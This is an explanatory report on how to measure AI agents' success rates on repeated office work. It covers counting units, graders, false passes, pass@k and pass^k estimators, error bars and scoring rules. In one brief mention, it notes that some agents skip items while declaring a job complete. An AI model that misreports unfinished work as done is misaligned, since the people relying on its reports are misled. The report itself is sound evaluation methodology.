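# Success rates for repeated agent tasks, and outputs that fail only on subtle requirements

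## What a success rate for repeated agent work counts

An AI agent is a computer system that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database and choosing each action based on the result of the last one. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that produces text and, in this setting, commands. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, a memory and a loop in which to act. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines agents similarly. It is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

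Companies increasingly give agents the same kind of job many times over, such as entering receipts, changing bookings or filling in claim forms. Anyone thinking of using an agent this way will want to know how often it gets the job right. The answer is usually a percentage, and it depends so heavily on what its author counted that two people can honestly report 98% and 0% for the same agent doing the same work.

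Suppose a firm receives its suppliers' invoices as PDF files, and an agent enters them into an accounting form. Each invoice is an item, meaning one unit of a repetitive workload, and the stack that the firm handles as one piece of work is a batch. The artefact is what the agent leaves behind for each item, which here is a new record in the accounts. In other jobs it might be a file, a completed form or a code change. The agent's closing message doesn't count as an artefact. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates this with a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

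A requirement is one condition that the artefact must meet and that someone could check separately, such as having the right invoice date. The grader is whatever decides whether the artefact passes or fails, and may be test code, a comparison of database records, another language model or a person.

In testing, a task is a job with defined inputs and criteria for success, and a trial is one complete attempt at a task, started from a fresh state. Anthropic uses both words this way, but usage varies. In the International Network's guidance, a "test item" is an individual question or problem, which is closer to a task than to an invoice. *OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) treats a stack of receipts for one expense report as a single task and each receipt as a "subtask". Ten invoices can therefore be ten tasks or one, depending on who set the test, and readers need to know which to interpret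 a figure like "80% of tasks".

### Ten invoices, three scores

Suppose the batch holds ten invoices and each entry has twelve requirements: the supplier, the invoice number, the purchase-order number, the invoice date, the due date, the currency, the net amount, the tax code, the tax amount, the total, the expense account and an attached scan of the original. The agent gets eight invoices entirely right. On invoice 4 it reads 03/04 as 4 March when the supplier meant 3 April. On invoice 9 it books printer cartridges as office equipment, although under the firm's rules they are office supplies. Everything else on those two entries is correct.

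| Unit | Rule for a pass | Passes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The condition holds | 118 of 120 | 98.3% |
| Item | All twelve requirements hold | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Batch | All ten invoices pass | 0 of 1 | 0% |

All three scores are correct. A developer trying to improve the agent would want the 98.3%, preferably split by field, because it shows how much already works and where the mistakes fall. The same figure suits a clerk who is going to check every entry anyway and wonders how many corrections to expect. Someone who approves and pays invoices one at a time has more use for the 80%, since the wrong date on invoice 4 does no harm to invoice 5. The batch score matters to whoever signs off the stack as a whole, say for a month-end report: invoice 4 now sits in March instead of April, and both months' totals are wrong. (From 0 of 1, admittedly, a reader learns that this batch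 failed and very little about the next one.)

Calculating one of these scores from another generally requires knowing how the errors are distributed. If both mistakes had been on invoice 4, the count by requirement would still be 118 of 120, but nine invoices would pass instead of eight. If ten requirements were broken, the score by requirement would be 110 of 120, or 91.7%, while the score by item could range from 90%, if all ten were on one invoice, to 0%, if every invoice had one.

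Real batches also tend to have requirements that don't belong to any single item. Wu and colleagues divide a repetitive job into a preparation phase, a phase for each item, and a closing phase with actions such as emailing the finished claim to the insurer. They report success by field, by subtask and by whole task, which correspond roughly to requirement, item and batch. An agent that enters all ten invoices perfectly but never submits the form would score 10 of 10 by item and 0 of 1 by batch.

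### The choices behind a reported rate

Besides the unit, the main choices behind a success rate for repeated office work are what goes in the denominator, whether the agent may have help, who grades the work and how strictly, and how many trials to run. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collates AI test results, argues that choices at every stage of a test can affect the result, which makes any two scores hard to compare.

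The denominator is probably the easiest thing to overlook. Suppose the stack had held twelve invoices. The agent entered ten, eight of them correctly, passed one with an illegible total to a clerk, and never opened the last. Its success rate is 80% of the invoices it entered, 73% of those it opened (8 of 11), or 67% of those in the stack (8 of 12). The firm may well think that handing over the illegible invoice was right, in which case the last figure becomes 75% (9 of 12). An agent that abandons, escalates or skips every difficult invoice will have a high success rate on the rest. Wu and colleagues describe agents that do skip items, declaring a job complete with some still untouched.

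A success rate can include or exclude trials that fail because of faults outside the agent. Anthropic engineers running a test of command-line work noticed tasks failing because of errors in the computing cluster, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Excluding such trials gives a fairer measure of the model, but including them may better reflect the service a customer would get if the customer's machines fail in similar ways.

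A success rate also depends on how much help the agent gets, such as retries. A tester who allows retries may report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, whereas pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Retries help much only if something reveals that the first attempt went wrong, which is obvious when a program crashes but not when printer cartridges are recorded in the wrong account.

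Human corrections also make the rate harder to interpret. If a clerk spots the wrong date on invoice 4 and fixes it before posting, nine invoices in ten end up right, but that 90% measures the agent and the clerk together. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft testing guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that claims about an agent specify whether a person stays involved. An agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist someone but fall well short for work that nobody checks.

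Anthropic sorts graders into code, models and people. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but brittle. For example, a script that compares supplier names letter by letter will reject "Ltd" where the answer key has "Limited". A language model can handle such differences, but its verdicts may change from one run to the next. Testers calibrate the models against human experts, who are slow and expensive. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also worries that automating grading pushes testers towards measuring whatever a machine can score easily. In the invoice case, they would check the amounts, which anyone can compare with the PDF, and neglect the account, which takes some knowledge of the firm's rules to check.

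The same grader can be strict or lenient. Under all-or-nothing scoring, an artefact passes only if it meets every requirement. Eight of the ten invoices above passed under that rule, but all ten would pass if meeting eleven of the twelve requirements were enough. *CL-bench Life* (2026), a test of how well language models use material from everyday life such as bank statements, applies the all-or-nothing rule by default but also includes pass rates at looser thresholds. A grader can also give partial credit, which is a score between pass and fail.

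Finally, the evaluator has to decide how many trials to run. An agent's results vary from run to run, even when the model's "temperature", the setting that controls randomness in its output, is zero. The way a provider groups requests on its servers can be enough to change an answer. The International Network therefore recommends several trials, and warns that the method of combining them affects what the test measures. If the agent enters invoice 4 correctly in two trials out of three, its average on that invoice is 67%. The invoice passes if the rule requires a majority or only one success, and fails if all three trials must succeed. Each trial also has to start from a clean state, as Anthropic advises. If the first trial's entries were still in the accounts, the agent could copy them in the second.

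### Two ways for a small error to disappear

Invoices 4 and 9 each meet eleven of their twelve requirements. An artefact that meets nearly all its requirements but fails one or a few is a near miss. Suppose the grader is a script that checks every field except the expense account. It fails invoice 4 because of the date and logs "fail", as it would if the agent had left the form blank, so the log doesn't distinguish this near miss from an ordinary failure. Invoice 9 has the right date and amounts but the wrong account. The script doesn't check the account, so it logs "pass". This is a false pass, in which the artefact breaks a requirement but the grader passes it. The reported rate is therefore 90% instead of 80%.

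The success rate is right for invoice 4 and lacks only detail, so a tester who kept the results for each field can go back and count how many requirements the entry met. Invoice 9 makes the rate itself wrong, and recounting the script's verdicts won't reveal the error. Somebody has to open the entry and compare it with the firm's rules. A failed entry like invoice 4 will usually come back to a clerk, who changes one date, but the cartridges on invoice 9 will stay under office equipment unless an auditor finds them.

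"Near miss" describes the entry itself, while "false pass" describes the entry together with its verdict, so invoice 9 can be both. Graders can also make the opposite error, a false fail, by rejecting an artefact that meets every legitimate requirement. An example is rejecting an entry only because it has "Ltd" for "Limited" when the firm accepts either.

Researchers use "near miss" in more than one sense. Several use it roughly as above but set different thresholds. In *IDE-Bench* (2026), a set of programming tasks, Mateega, Yang and colleagues apply it to runs in which the agent implements the core fix but fails a small number of tests. In *ContextGuard* (2026), Jin, Wang and colleagues use it for responses that miss only a few of many criteria, and count both those that miss up to three and those that miss up to five. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026)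 uses the narrowest definition, in which a near miss fails exactly one criterion.

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) uses "near miss" differently, for a case where the agent skips a check that the rules require but still reaches the correct outcome. For example, an agent that never compares an invoice with its purchase order would qualify if the two happened to match, even with all twelve fields correct. *PolicyGuide* (2026) uses the term the same way. This meaning is closer to the one in workplace safety, where an error makes harm possible but a control or an alert person stops it. Apolitical's *Learning before harm* applies the workplace meaning to public bodies' use of AI. From here on, this report calls a skipped check with a lucky result a latent failure, and uses "near miss" only for an artefact with one or a few broken requirements.

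### The same invoice again, or the next one

"Repeated work" can mean doing many different tasks of the same kind or doing one task many times. An accounts office might have an agent enter five hundred different invoices, once each. A tester might have it enter the same invoice five times, each time from a fresh copy of the accounts, to see whether it does the same thing every time. Both produce a success rate, but only the second shows how consistently the agent handles the same invoice.

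Suppose two agents each go through the ten invoices five times. One always fails invoices 4 and 9. The other fails a different two on each pass, so it fails every invoice once. Both succeed in 40 of 50 trials, and nobody could tell them apart after a single pass. Princeton University's comment uses this distinction to argue that repeated runs should be a basic part of any test, because a firm can do something about failures only when they keep to a fixed and identifiable set of tasks. It could, for instance, send every invoice with an ambiguous date to a clerk.

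A success rate on ten test invoices may not hold for everything the firm will receive next year, because the ten may have been unusually tidy. The draft NIST guidance, as the Princeton comment summarises it, treats the variation in a result as the sum of two parts, one from randomness in the model's output and one from chance in which items ended up in the test. Running more trials on the same ten invoices reduces only the uncertainty from the model's randomness. To reduce the uncertainty from the choice of invoices, the tester needs more invoices, preferably from more suppliers. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a separate NIST publication, propose statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each item and split the variance into its sources. NIST hopes the work's users will include buyers of AI systems, who mostly care about how a system will handle future invoices.

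Trials and items also differ in whether a mistake can spread. Each trial starts from a fresh state, so a mistake in one can't affect the next, but invoices in a stack usually share one form and one set of accounts. Wu and colleagues point out that an entry in the wrong field can displace a later one, and that a single wrong amount will make the final summary wrong. Ten bad entries may therefore have one cause, so raising the success rate for a single invoice to the tenth power could badly misjudge the chance that all ten are entered correctly.

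## The mathematics of succeeding every time

Raising a success rate to a power gives the right answer only for independent trials of a single task. If an agent enters a particular invoice correctly with probability p, and each trial starts from a fresh copy of the accounts, the chance of k correct entries in a row is p^k. At p = 0.8, that is 64% for two trials, 33% for five and 17% for eight.

The three standard measures all depend on p, the probability that one trial of a task succeeds. For a single task, pass@1 is p. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k because (1 − p)^k is the probability that all k fail. pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed, which is p^k. When a test has many tasks, testers calculate the measure for each task and average the results. pass@k and pass^k are equal at k = 1 and diverge quickly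 as k increases. At p = 0.8, pass@8 is above 99.999% and pass^8 is 16.8%.

### When one success is enough

Pass@k comes from research on programs that write programs. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) described a system that translated pseudocode into C++. The system tried candidate programs until one passed a set of public tests or it used up its budget of attempts. Hidden tests then checked the program it had settled on. The measure was called "success rate at B", where B was the budget. The system succeeded on 44.7% of programs with a budget of 100 attempts, and on about 25% when it had to submit its first translation. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) credited this work and made pass@k the standard measure for code. The paper's model, OpenAI's Codex, solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt each and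 70.2% with 100.

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score from picking the best of k attempts using an oracle that already knows the tests. An improved version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with a single attempt. When the researchers used the unit tests to pick the best of 100 attempts, it solved 77.5%. When they instead picked the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, so most of the benefit of the extra attempts depended on having the tests.

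pass@k is therefore the right measure when attempts are cheap, a failed one does no damage, and a trustworthy check can pick out a good one. Repairing a program that has a thorough test suite fits well. Entering invoices mostly doesn't, since mistakes like the misfiled printer cartridges go unnoticed.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service. In its test, an agent handles shop orders or airline bookings for a customer played by a second language model. The customer's request stays the same across trials, but the wording varies. A real airline gets the same request from thousands of people, each of whom has one conversation and expects it to work, rather than holding eight and keeping the best. pass^k suits such work, where the same task recurs and every failure affects someone.

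### Estimating from a limited number of trials

The tester doesn't know p and has only a record of c successes in n trials. Suppose the agent enters one invoice ten times and gets it right eight times. To estimate pass^8, imagine picking eight of the ten results at random and asking how often all eight are successes. There are 45 ways to pick eight from ten, and only one of them avoids both failures, so the estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. In general,

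pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and is zero if k is larger than n. pass@k works the same way through the failures. The chance that k randomly picked results are all failures is C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), which gives

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

With eight successes in ten, pass@2 comes to 1 − 1/45, or 97.8%.

Both estimators are unbiased, meaning that if the tester repeated the ten-trial exercise many times, the estimates would average out at the true value. For any set of k trials chosen in advance, the probability that all of them succeed is p^k. The estimate of p^k is the share of all such sets in which every trial succeeded, so its long-run average is also p^k, even though the sets overlap. Chen and colleagues prove that the pass@k estimator is unbiased by summing over every possible value of c.

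There is a tempting shortcut, which is to put the observed success rate straight into the formula. Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), a short guide for developers, gives (c/n)^k as the formula for pass^k. For eight successes in ten and k = 8 it gives 16.8% instead of 2.2%. Writing both as products shows where they part:

- Unbiased: 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3 = 2.2%
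- Plug-in: 8/10 × 8/10 × 8/10 × 8/10 × 8/10 × 8/10 × 8/10 × 8/10 = 16.8%

The plug-in calculation puts each result back before picking the next one, so one lucky trial can count several times over.

If p is 0.8, then pass^8 is 16.8%, and the unbiased estimate from these ten trials is far off. The plug-in is closer here because the trials were typical, which the tester can't know. The same agent will get nine or ten right in 38% of such tests, and the plug-in then returns 43% or 100%. When the agent gets only seven right, the plug-in returns 6%. The overshoots are much larger than the undershoots, so over many tests the plug-in averages 28.7%. The unbiased estimate returns 20% for nine successes, 100% for ten and zero for anything below eight, and it averages 16.8%, the true value.

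| Trials of the task | Unbiased estimate of pass^8 when exactly 80% succeed | Long-run average of the plug-in, true value 16.8% | Standard deviation of the unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2% | 28.7% | 30 points |
| 20 | 10.2% | 22.7% | 18 points |
| 40 | 13.7% | 19.7% | 11 points |

The plug-in estimate of pass@k errs in the other direction and is too low on average. An agent with a 20% chance of success on each trial has a true pass@8 of 83.2%, but the plug-in estimate from ten trials averages 71.3%. Chen and colleagues found that the gap doesn't fully close even when the number of trials is more than five times k. They also point out that a model can seem to improve merely because someone ran it more often.

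The last column of the table shows why it helps to run many more trials than k. An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise, and when n equals k it can only be 0% or 100% for each task. Averaging over many tasks reduces this scatter but not the plug-in estimate's bias, which has the same direction on every task. When n is large and k is small, the two estimates are nearly equal. In the guide's example of 70 successes in 100 trials with k = 3, the plug-in estimate is 34.3% and the unbiased estimate is 33.9%.

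Even a perfect record on one task can greatly overstate an agent's reliability. Ten successes in ten trials give an estimated pass^8 of 100%, but an agent with a success probability of 0.74 will succeed ten times in a row about one time in twenty, and its true pass^8 is 9%.

### Two agents with the same average

These measures quantify the earlier contrast between failures that vary from run to run and failures that stay on the same two invoices. Agent A succeeds 80% of the time on each of ten tasks, while agent B always succeeds on eight of them and never on the other two. The first four rows below compare the agents on the usual measures and on a stream of work, and the last two cover the case where no task repeats.

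| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | over 99.999% | 80% |
| pass^8 | 16.8% | 80% |
| Eight tasks drawn at random with replacement, all correct | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Eight different tasks drawn from the ten, all correct | 16.8% | 2.2% |
| All ten tasks once each, all correct | 10.7% | 0% |

pass@8 favours A, which will get any task right sooner or later, and pass^8 favours B, which never changes its mind. For B, pass@1, pass@8 and pass^8 are all the same number, because repeating a task tells the tester nothing new.

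People tend to get the fourth row wrong. Each agent has an 80% chance of succeeding on each draw, A because it has a 20% risk of failing any task, and B because it always fails two tasks in ten. The draws are independent, so each agent completes the stream of eight with probability 0.8^8. B's pass^8 of 80% doesn't apply here because it describes picking one task and doing that task eight times. The stream figure is the relevant one for an office that enters different invoices.

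*Pass@k vs Pass^k* conflates pass^k with pass@1 raised to the power k. It gives 0.7^3, or 34.3%, as the chance that an agent that succeeds on 70% of flight-rebooking requests will handle three in a row. That is correct for three requests that arrive at random, provided a mistake on one can't affect the next, but it equals pass^3 only if every request is equally hard. If some requests are harder than others, pass^k averaged over tasks is always higher than pass@1 raised to the power k, and for agent B it is nearly five times as high. Pooling runs from different tasks also gives too low a figure. If B runs each task ten times and the tester puts the total of 80 successes in 100 runs into the unbiased formula, the result is 15.6% instead of 80%.

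The gap between pass^k and the average success rate raised to the power k shows how unevenly an agent's successes are spread across tasks. In Yao and colleagues' original test, GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks in a single trial and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been 1.9%. GPT-4o was therefore between A and B, nearly always completing some tasks and seldom completing others. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts tests of this type to Southeast Asian languages, reports pass^3 divided by pass@1 as a measure of robustness. A scores 0.64 on this measure and B scores 1. The ratio should be read alongside the success rate, because an agent that always completes the same tenth of the tasks and always fails the rest also scores 1.

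### Fifty tasks run twenty times

A test of 50 tasks with 20 runs each yields 1,000 results. The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the score and the value it estimates. For a percentage, the textbook formula is √(p(1−p)/number of observations). If each result counts as one observation, a score of 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points.

That formula assumes independent observations, but 20 runs of one task all share that task's difficulty. In the extreme case, 25 of the 50 tasks always pass and the other 25 always fail. Repeat runs then add no information about how the agent would do on other tasks, so the test effectively has 50 observations, and the standard error is √(0.25/50), or about 7 points. The 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors either side of 50%, is 36% to 64%. The textbook formula gives 47% to 53%.

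Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the general rule. The rule combines the two sources of uncertainty described earlier, the choice of tasks and the randomness in the agent's output. With N tasks and K runs of each,

standard error² = (V_between + V_within / K) / N

V_between is the variance of the success probability across tasks, and V_within is the average of p(1−p) over tasks. Agent A has all its variance within tasks, and B has all of it between tasks. If each agent ran each of its ten tasks 20 times, and the ten were a random sample of the firm's work, A's 80% would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points and B's about 13.

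The tester doesn't need to know either variance. They can calculate one score per task, whether pass@1 or pass^k, and use the spread of those N scores to calculate a standard error clustered by task. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) does the equivalent for a different measure. It scores the similarity of every pair of an agent's outputs on a task, averages those scores within the task, and calculates the uncertainty from the spread of the averages across tasks.

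Resampling by task is another way to get the same answer. A computer draws 50 tasks at random from the original 50, with replacement, and keeps all 20 runs of each task it draws. Some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. The computer recalculates the score, repeats the procedure a few thousand times, and reports the standard deviation of the scores. Resampling the 1,000 runs individually would ignore the grouping by task and give the misleading 1.6 again. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because its paraphrases of one question aren't independent. It also cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical test pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

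Tasks can also be related to each other. When Miller reanalysed a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, treating each passage as a cluster tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. Invoices from one supplier are probably related in the same way, since an agent that misreads the supplier's date format once will keep misreading it. A tester with 500 invoices from 12 suppliers should therefore resample suppliers rather than individual invoices. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library, can do these calculations from a table of individual items.

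All of this assumes that the 50 tasks represent a larger population, but a firm might file the same 50 forms every month and care about no others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the two kinds of uncertainty data noise and prediction noise, and notes that only prediction noise matters when the goal is to do well on a fixed list of questions, as in a driving theory test that publishes its questions. The squared standard error is then V_within / (N × K). In the half-and-half example it is zero, because every run of the 50 tasks will score exactly 50%.

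So the correct standard error in that example is 7 points for new tasks and 0 for the fixed list. Pooling gives 1.6, which is wrong for both. The pooled standard error is generally too small for new tasks and too large for a fixed list, and it is correct for both only when all the tasks are equally hard, as they are for agent A.

### How many tasks and how many runs

Miller's formula also shows how to spend a testing budget. Suppose an agent's success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 over the tasks. V_between is then 1/12 and V_within is 1/6. Moving from one run per task to two cuts the variance of the score by a third, and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. With 1,000 trials to spend, the options look like this:

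| Design | Standard error of pass@1 | Can it estimate pass^8? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks, 1 run each | 1.6 points | No |
| 100 tasks, 10 runs each | 3.2 points | Yes, roughly |
| 50 tasks, 20 runs each | 4.3 points | Yes, with less scatter on each task |

For estimating the average success rate, new tasks are a better use of a testing budget than repeats if they cost no more. They often cost more, because somebody has to write each task and its correct answer. A tester who wants to estimate pass^8 has to run each task at least eight times, because fewer runs can't give an unbiased estimate for that task.

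Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to get steadier results unless the agent will actually work at the lower setting. In an idealised true-or-false test where the chances of passing are spread evenly from 0 to 1, setting the temperature to zero turns every probability above one half into a certain pass and every one below into a certain fail. This eliminates V_within but triples V_between from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs can't reduce V_between.

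Comparing two agents takes more data than measuring one. Both should do the same tasks, so that the tester can subtract one agent's score from the other's on each task. An invoice that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other, and the subtraction removes much of that shared difficulty. A power calculation then gives the size of test needed to detect a difference of δ. Miller's version is

N = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A² / K_A + σ_B² / K_B) / δ²

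Here ω² is the variance, from task to task, of the difference between the two agents' success probabilities, while σ² is V_within and K the number of runs for each agent. The 7.85 corresponds to the usual choices of a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. In Miller's worked example, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions. (The example contains a slip. Its assumptions are evenly spread probabilities with a correlation of 0.5 between the models, and these make ω² equal to 1/12, not 1/9. With that corrected, 727 questions are enough.)

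On the same assumptions, with V_within at 1/6 for each agent, a 50-task test with one run per task can reliably detect only differences of about 26 points or more. Twenty runs per task lower that threshold to 12 or 13 points, and unlimited runs lower it to 11. Fifty tasks are therefore too few to reliably distinguish two agents that are 5 points apart, no matter how many times each task is run.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a fixed set of 500 real software issues. The gap between an agent's highest and lowest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points. They calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 full runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36, because halving the difference quadruples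 the number of runs needed.

Those numbers cover only prediction noise, because every run used the same 500 issues. Wang objects to measuring noise solely across reruns because this leaves out data noise, the uncertainty about which questions are in the test. The omission may matter little when comparing two closely related agents. When Wang compared models question by question, prediction noise was typically larger than data noise. Between two versions of a model in training, tested on SWE-bench Verified, data noise was only about a sixth as large. Repeated runs are therefore a good way to find out whether a small change to an agent helped. They are less useful for predicting how the agent will do on next year's invoices, because that prediction involves no comparison with a similar agent to cancel out the effect of the invoices' difficulty.

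### Unit tests are not attempts

All these formulas take n to be the number of separate trials. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, describe a mistake in which n becomes the number of unit tests that a grader runs on one submission, and c the number that pass. (A unit test is a small automatic check of one piece of a program's behaviour.) In their example, one agent submits a program that passes 4 of its 10 tests. Another submits a program that passes 2 of 5. Each agent has made a single attempt and each attempt has failed, but the pass@5 formula gives

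- 4 of 10 tests: 1 − C(6, 5) / C(10, 5) = 1 − 6/252 = 0.976
- 2 of 5 tests: 1 − C(3, 5) / C(5, 5) = 1 − 0 = 1.000

Both programs pass 40% of their tests, and the second scores higher only because it has fewer tests. The first score is presented as the chance that at least one of five attempts works. It is actually the chance that five tests picked at random from the ten include at least one that passed, which isn't useful. One failed attempt supports a very rough estimate of 0 for pass@1 and no estimate of pass@5.

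The tests aren't independent either, because they all run against the same code and one bad line can fail several of them. The same mistake would overstate the result for invoice 4, the entry that had the wrong date but met its other eleven requirements. If its twelve requirements were counted as twelve attempts with eleven successes, its pass@2 would be 100%.

To see how large the distortion could be, Jiang and colleagues simulated three agents making eight attempts at each of ten tasks. The mistaken calculation gave the agents pass@5 scores between 0.96 and 0.98, while the correct one gave 0.00 to 0.13. The agents' ranking did not change in this case. The simulation shows that the error can be this large, but not how often it occurs in published results. The paper presents the mistake as current practice, but the implementation it analyzes is from its own framework, CodeBench.

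They also ran a small pilot in which a real agent made one attempt at each of five SWE-bench Verified tasks. Its submissions passed 80% of the hidden tests on average, and it resolved one of the five tasks. Five tasks from a single code repository aren't enough to estimate either rate reliably, but the pilot shows that the two can differ widely on the same tasks.

Jiang and colleagues call their corrected measure reliability@k, a name that is also easy to misread. It is the ordinary pass@k formula with n restored to the number of attempts, so reliability@5 is still the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds. Agent A would have a reliability@5 of 99.97% but a pass^5 of 33%.

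## Rules for scoring one artefact and a whole batch

A program that passes four of its ten tests counts as a failed attempt under some scoring rules and earns partial credit under others. Anthropic describes binary scoring, in which every grader must pass; weighted scoring, in which the combined score must reach a threshold; and hybrids of the two. A perfect artefact passes under all of them, so the choice of rule matters mostly for artefacts that are partly right.

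Take three more entries from the accounts office, each with the same twelve requirements as before:

- The wrong-supplier entry names a company whose name resembles the real supplier's. It meets 11 of the 12 requirements.
- The wrong-dates entry swaps day and month in both the invoice date and the due date. It meets 10.
- The three-slips entry has no purchase-order number, no scan and the wrong expense account. It meets 9.

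Write x_j = 1 if an entry meets requirement j and x_j = 0 if it doesn't, with m requirements in all. The common rules are then:

- All-or-nothing: x_1 × x_2 × … × x_m
- Fraction met: (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_m) / m
- Weighted rubric: w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + w_mx_m, where the weights add up to 1
- Pass mark: the entry passes if its score is at least some threshold T
- Cap: the score, or the lowest cap attached to any broken critical requirement, whichever is smaller (a cap of zero is a gate)
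- Expected cost: (1 − x_1)c_1 + (1 − x_2)c_2 + … + (1 − x_m)c_m, where c_j is the average loss from breaking requirement j

Suppose the firm's rubric gives 15 points out of 100 to the supplier, 10 to each date, 3 to the expense account, 2 each to the purchase-order number and the scan, and 58 to the other six requirements. Suppose also that clerks notice a wrong supplier nine times in ten and spend $5 of their time correcting it, while an unnoticed one loses the firm $2,000 on average. The expected cost of a wrong supplier is then 0.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $2,000, or $204.50. We also assume that each wrong date costs $20, and that a mistake in the expense account, the purchase-order number or the scan costs $4.

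| Rule | Wrong supplier | Wrong dates | Three slips | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | All tie |
| Fraction met | 91.7% | 83.3% | 75% | Supplier, dates, slips |
| Weighted rubric | 85% | 80% | 93% | Slips, supplier, dates |
| Weighted, pass mark 75% | Pass | Pass | Pass | All tie |
| Weighted, pass mark 90% | Fail | Fail | Pass | Slips, then a tie |
| Weighted, wrong supplier capped at 30% | 30% | 80% | 93% | Slips, dates, supplier |
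| Expected cost | $204.50 | $40 | $12 | Slips, dates, supplier |

Ranking the three entries by the fraction met reverses their ranking by expected cost. With a pass mark of 75%, the firm would also accept an entry that may send money to the wrong company.

Expected cost comes closest to what the firm cares about but is the hardest to work out, because it depends on what happens after the agent finishes. If the bank checked payees' names and the office therefore caught 999 wrong suppliers in 1,000, the expected cost of that error would fall to about $7, and the wrong-supplier entry would become the cheapest of the three. Adding up costs also assumes that errors don't interact, but a clerk who spots one swapped date will probably fix the other at the same time.

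### Pass marks and caps in practice

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, tested how much a pass mark affects a ranking of models. Their 300 tasks include scheduling, handling email and advising simulated clients. The score for a trial is

score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

Completion is scored on a weighted rubric. Robustness is the share of tool types that the agent got working again after testers deliberately made them fail. Safety is a gate that drops to zero if the agent takes any forbidden action. A trial passes if it scores 0.75 or above.

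In the main experiments the testers injected no failures, so the formula set robustness to 1. Every trial that breaks no safety rule therefore starts with a score of 0.2 and can pass without full completion, since it needs a completion score of only 0.69.

Ye and colleagues ranked their models by pass^3, the share of tasks that a model passes in all three trials, then ranked them again at other thresholds. They compared the rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and falls as more pairs swap places. Their 14 models make 91 pairs. In the table below, the second column follows from their formula and the last from their correlations.

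| Threshold | Completion needed to pass | Correlation with the ranking at 0.75 | Pairs that swap, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 50% | 0.80 | 9 of 91 |
| 0.65 | 56% | 0.87 | 6 |
| 0.70 | 63% | 0.89 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 69% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 75% | 0.93 | 3 |
| 0.85 | 81% | 0.82 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 88% | 0.74 | 12 |

The models' ranking is fairly stable near 0.75 and less stable at the extremes. Some of the changes in rank probably mean little, since four models had pass^3 scores between 55.8% and 57.8%, a gap of four tasks out of 199. The correlations also measure only how similar the rankings are. Every model's pass^3 could fall steeply at 0.90 without changing the ranking, and a firm deciding whether to trust an agent with its email needs to know the actual score.

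Changing the rubric's weights had a similar effect. With completion weighted at 0.5 instead of 0.8, the correlation for pass^3 was 0.78. When no tools fail, that weight lowers the completion needed for a pass to 50%, as a threshold of 0.60 does, so the two checks are largely redundant.

The safety gate can determine the score for a task. In one task, an email asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, but the contact list has three people named Zhang. Messaging one of them without asking first breaks a safety rule. Nine of the 14 models scored zero on all three trials. Ye and colleagues deliberately treat minor and severe violations alike, arguing that an agent that takes one forbidden, irreversible action isn't even partly fit for use. They record the type of each violation, so anyone who disagrees can apply graded penalties to the published data.

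Caps allow scores between full credit and zero. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or modify other agents from a written requirement, then tested the results on cases the builders hadn't seen. One requirement was for an agent that translates scientific PDFs. Its translations can score at most 35 out of 100 if they omit a quarter or more of the text, 40 if they repeatedly corrupt formulas or values, and 45 if they materially reverse the meaning. If more than one cap applies, the lowest is used.

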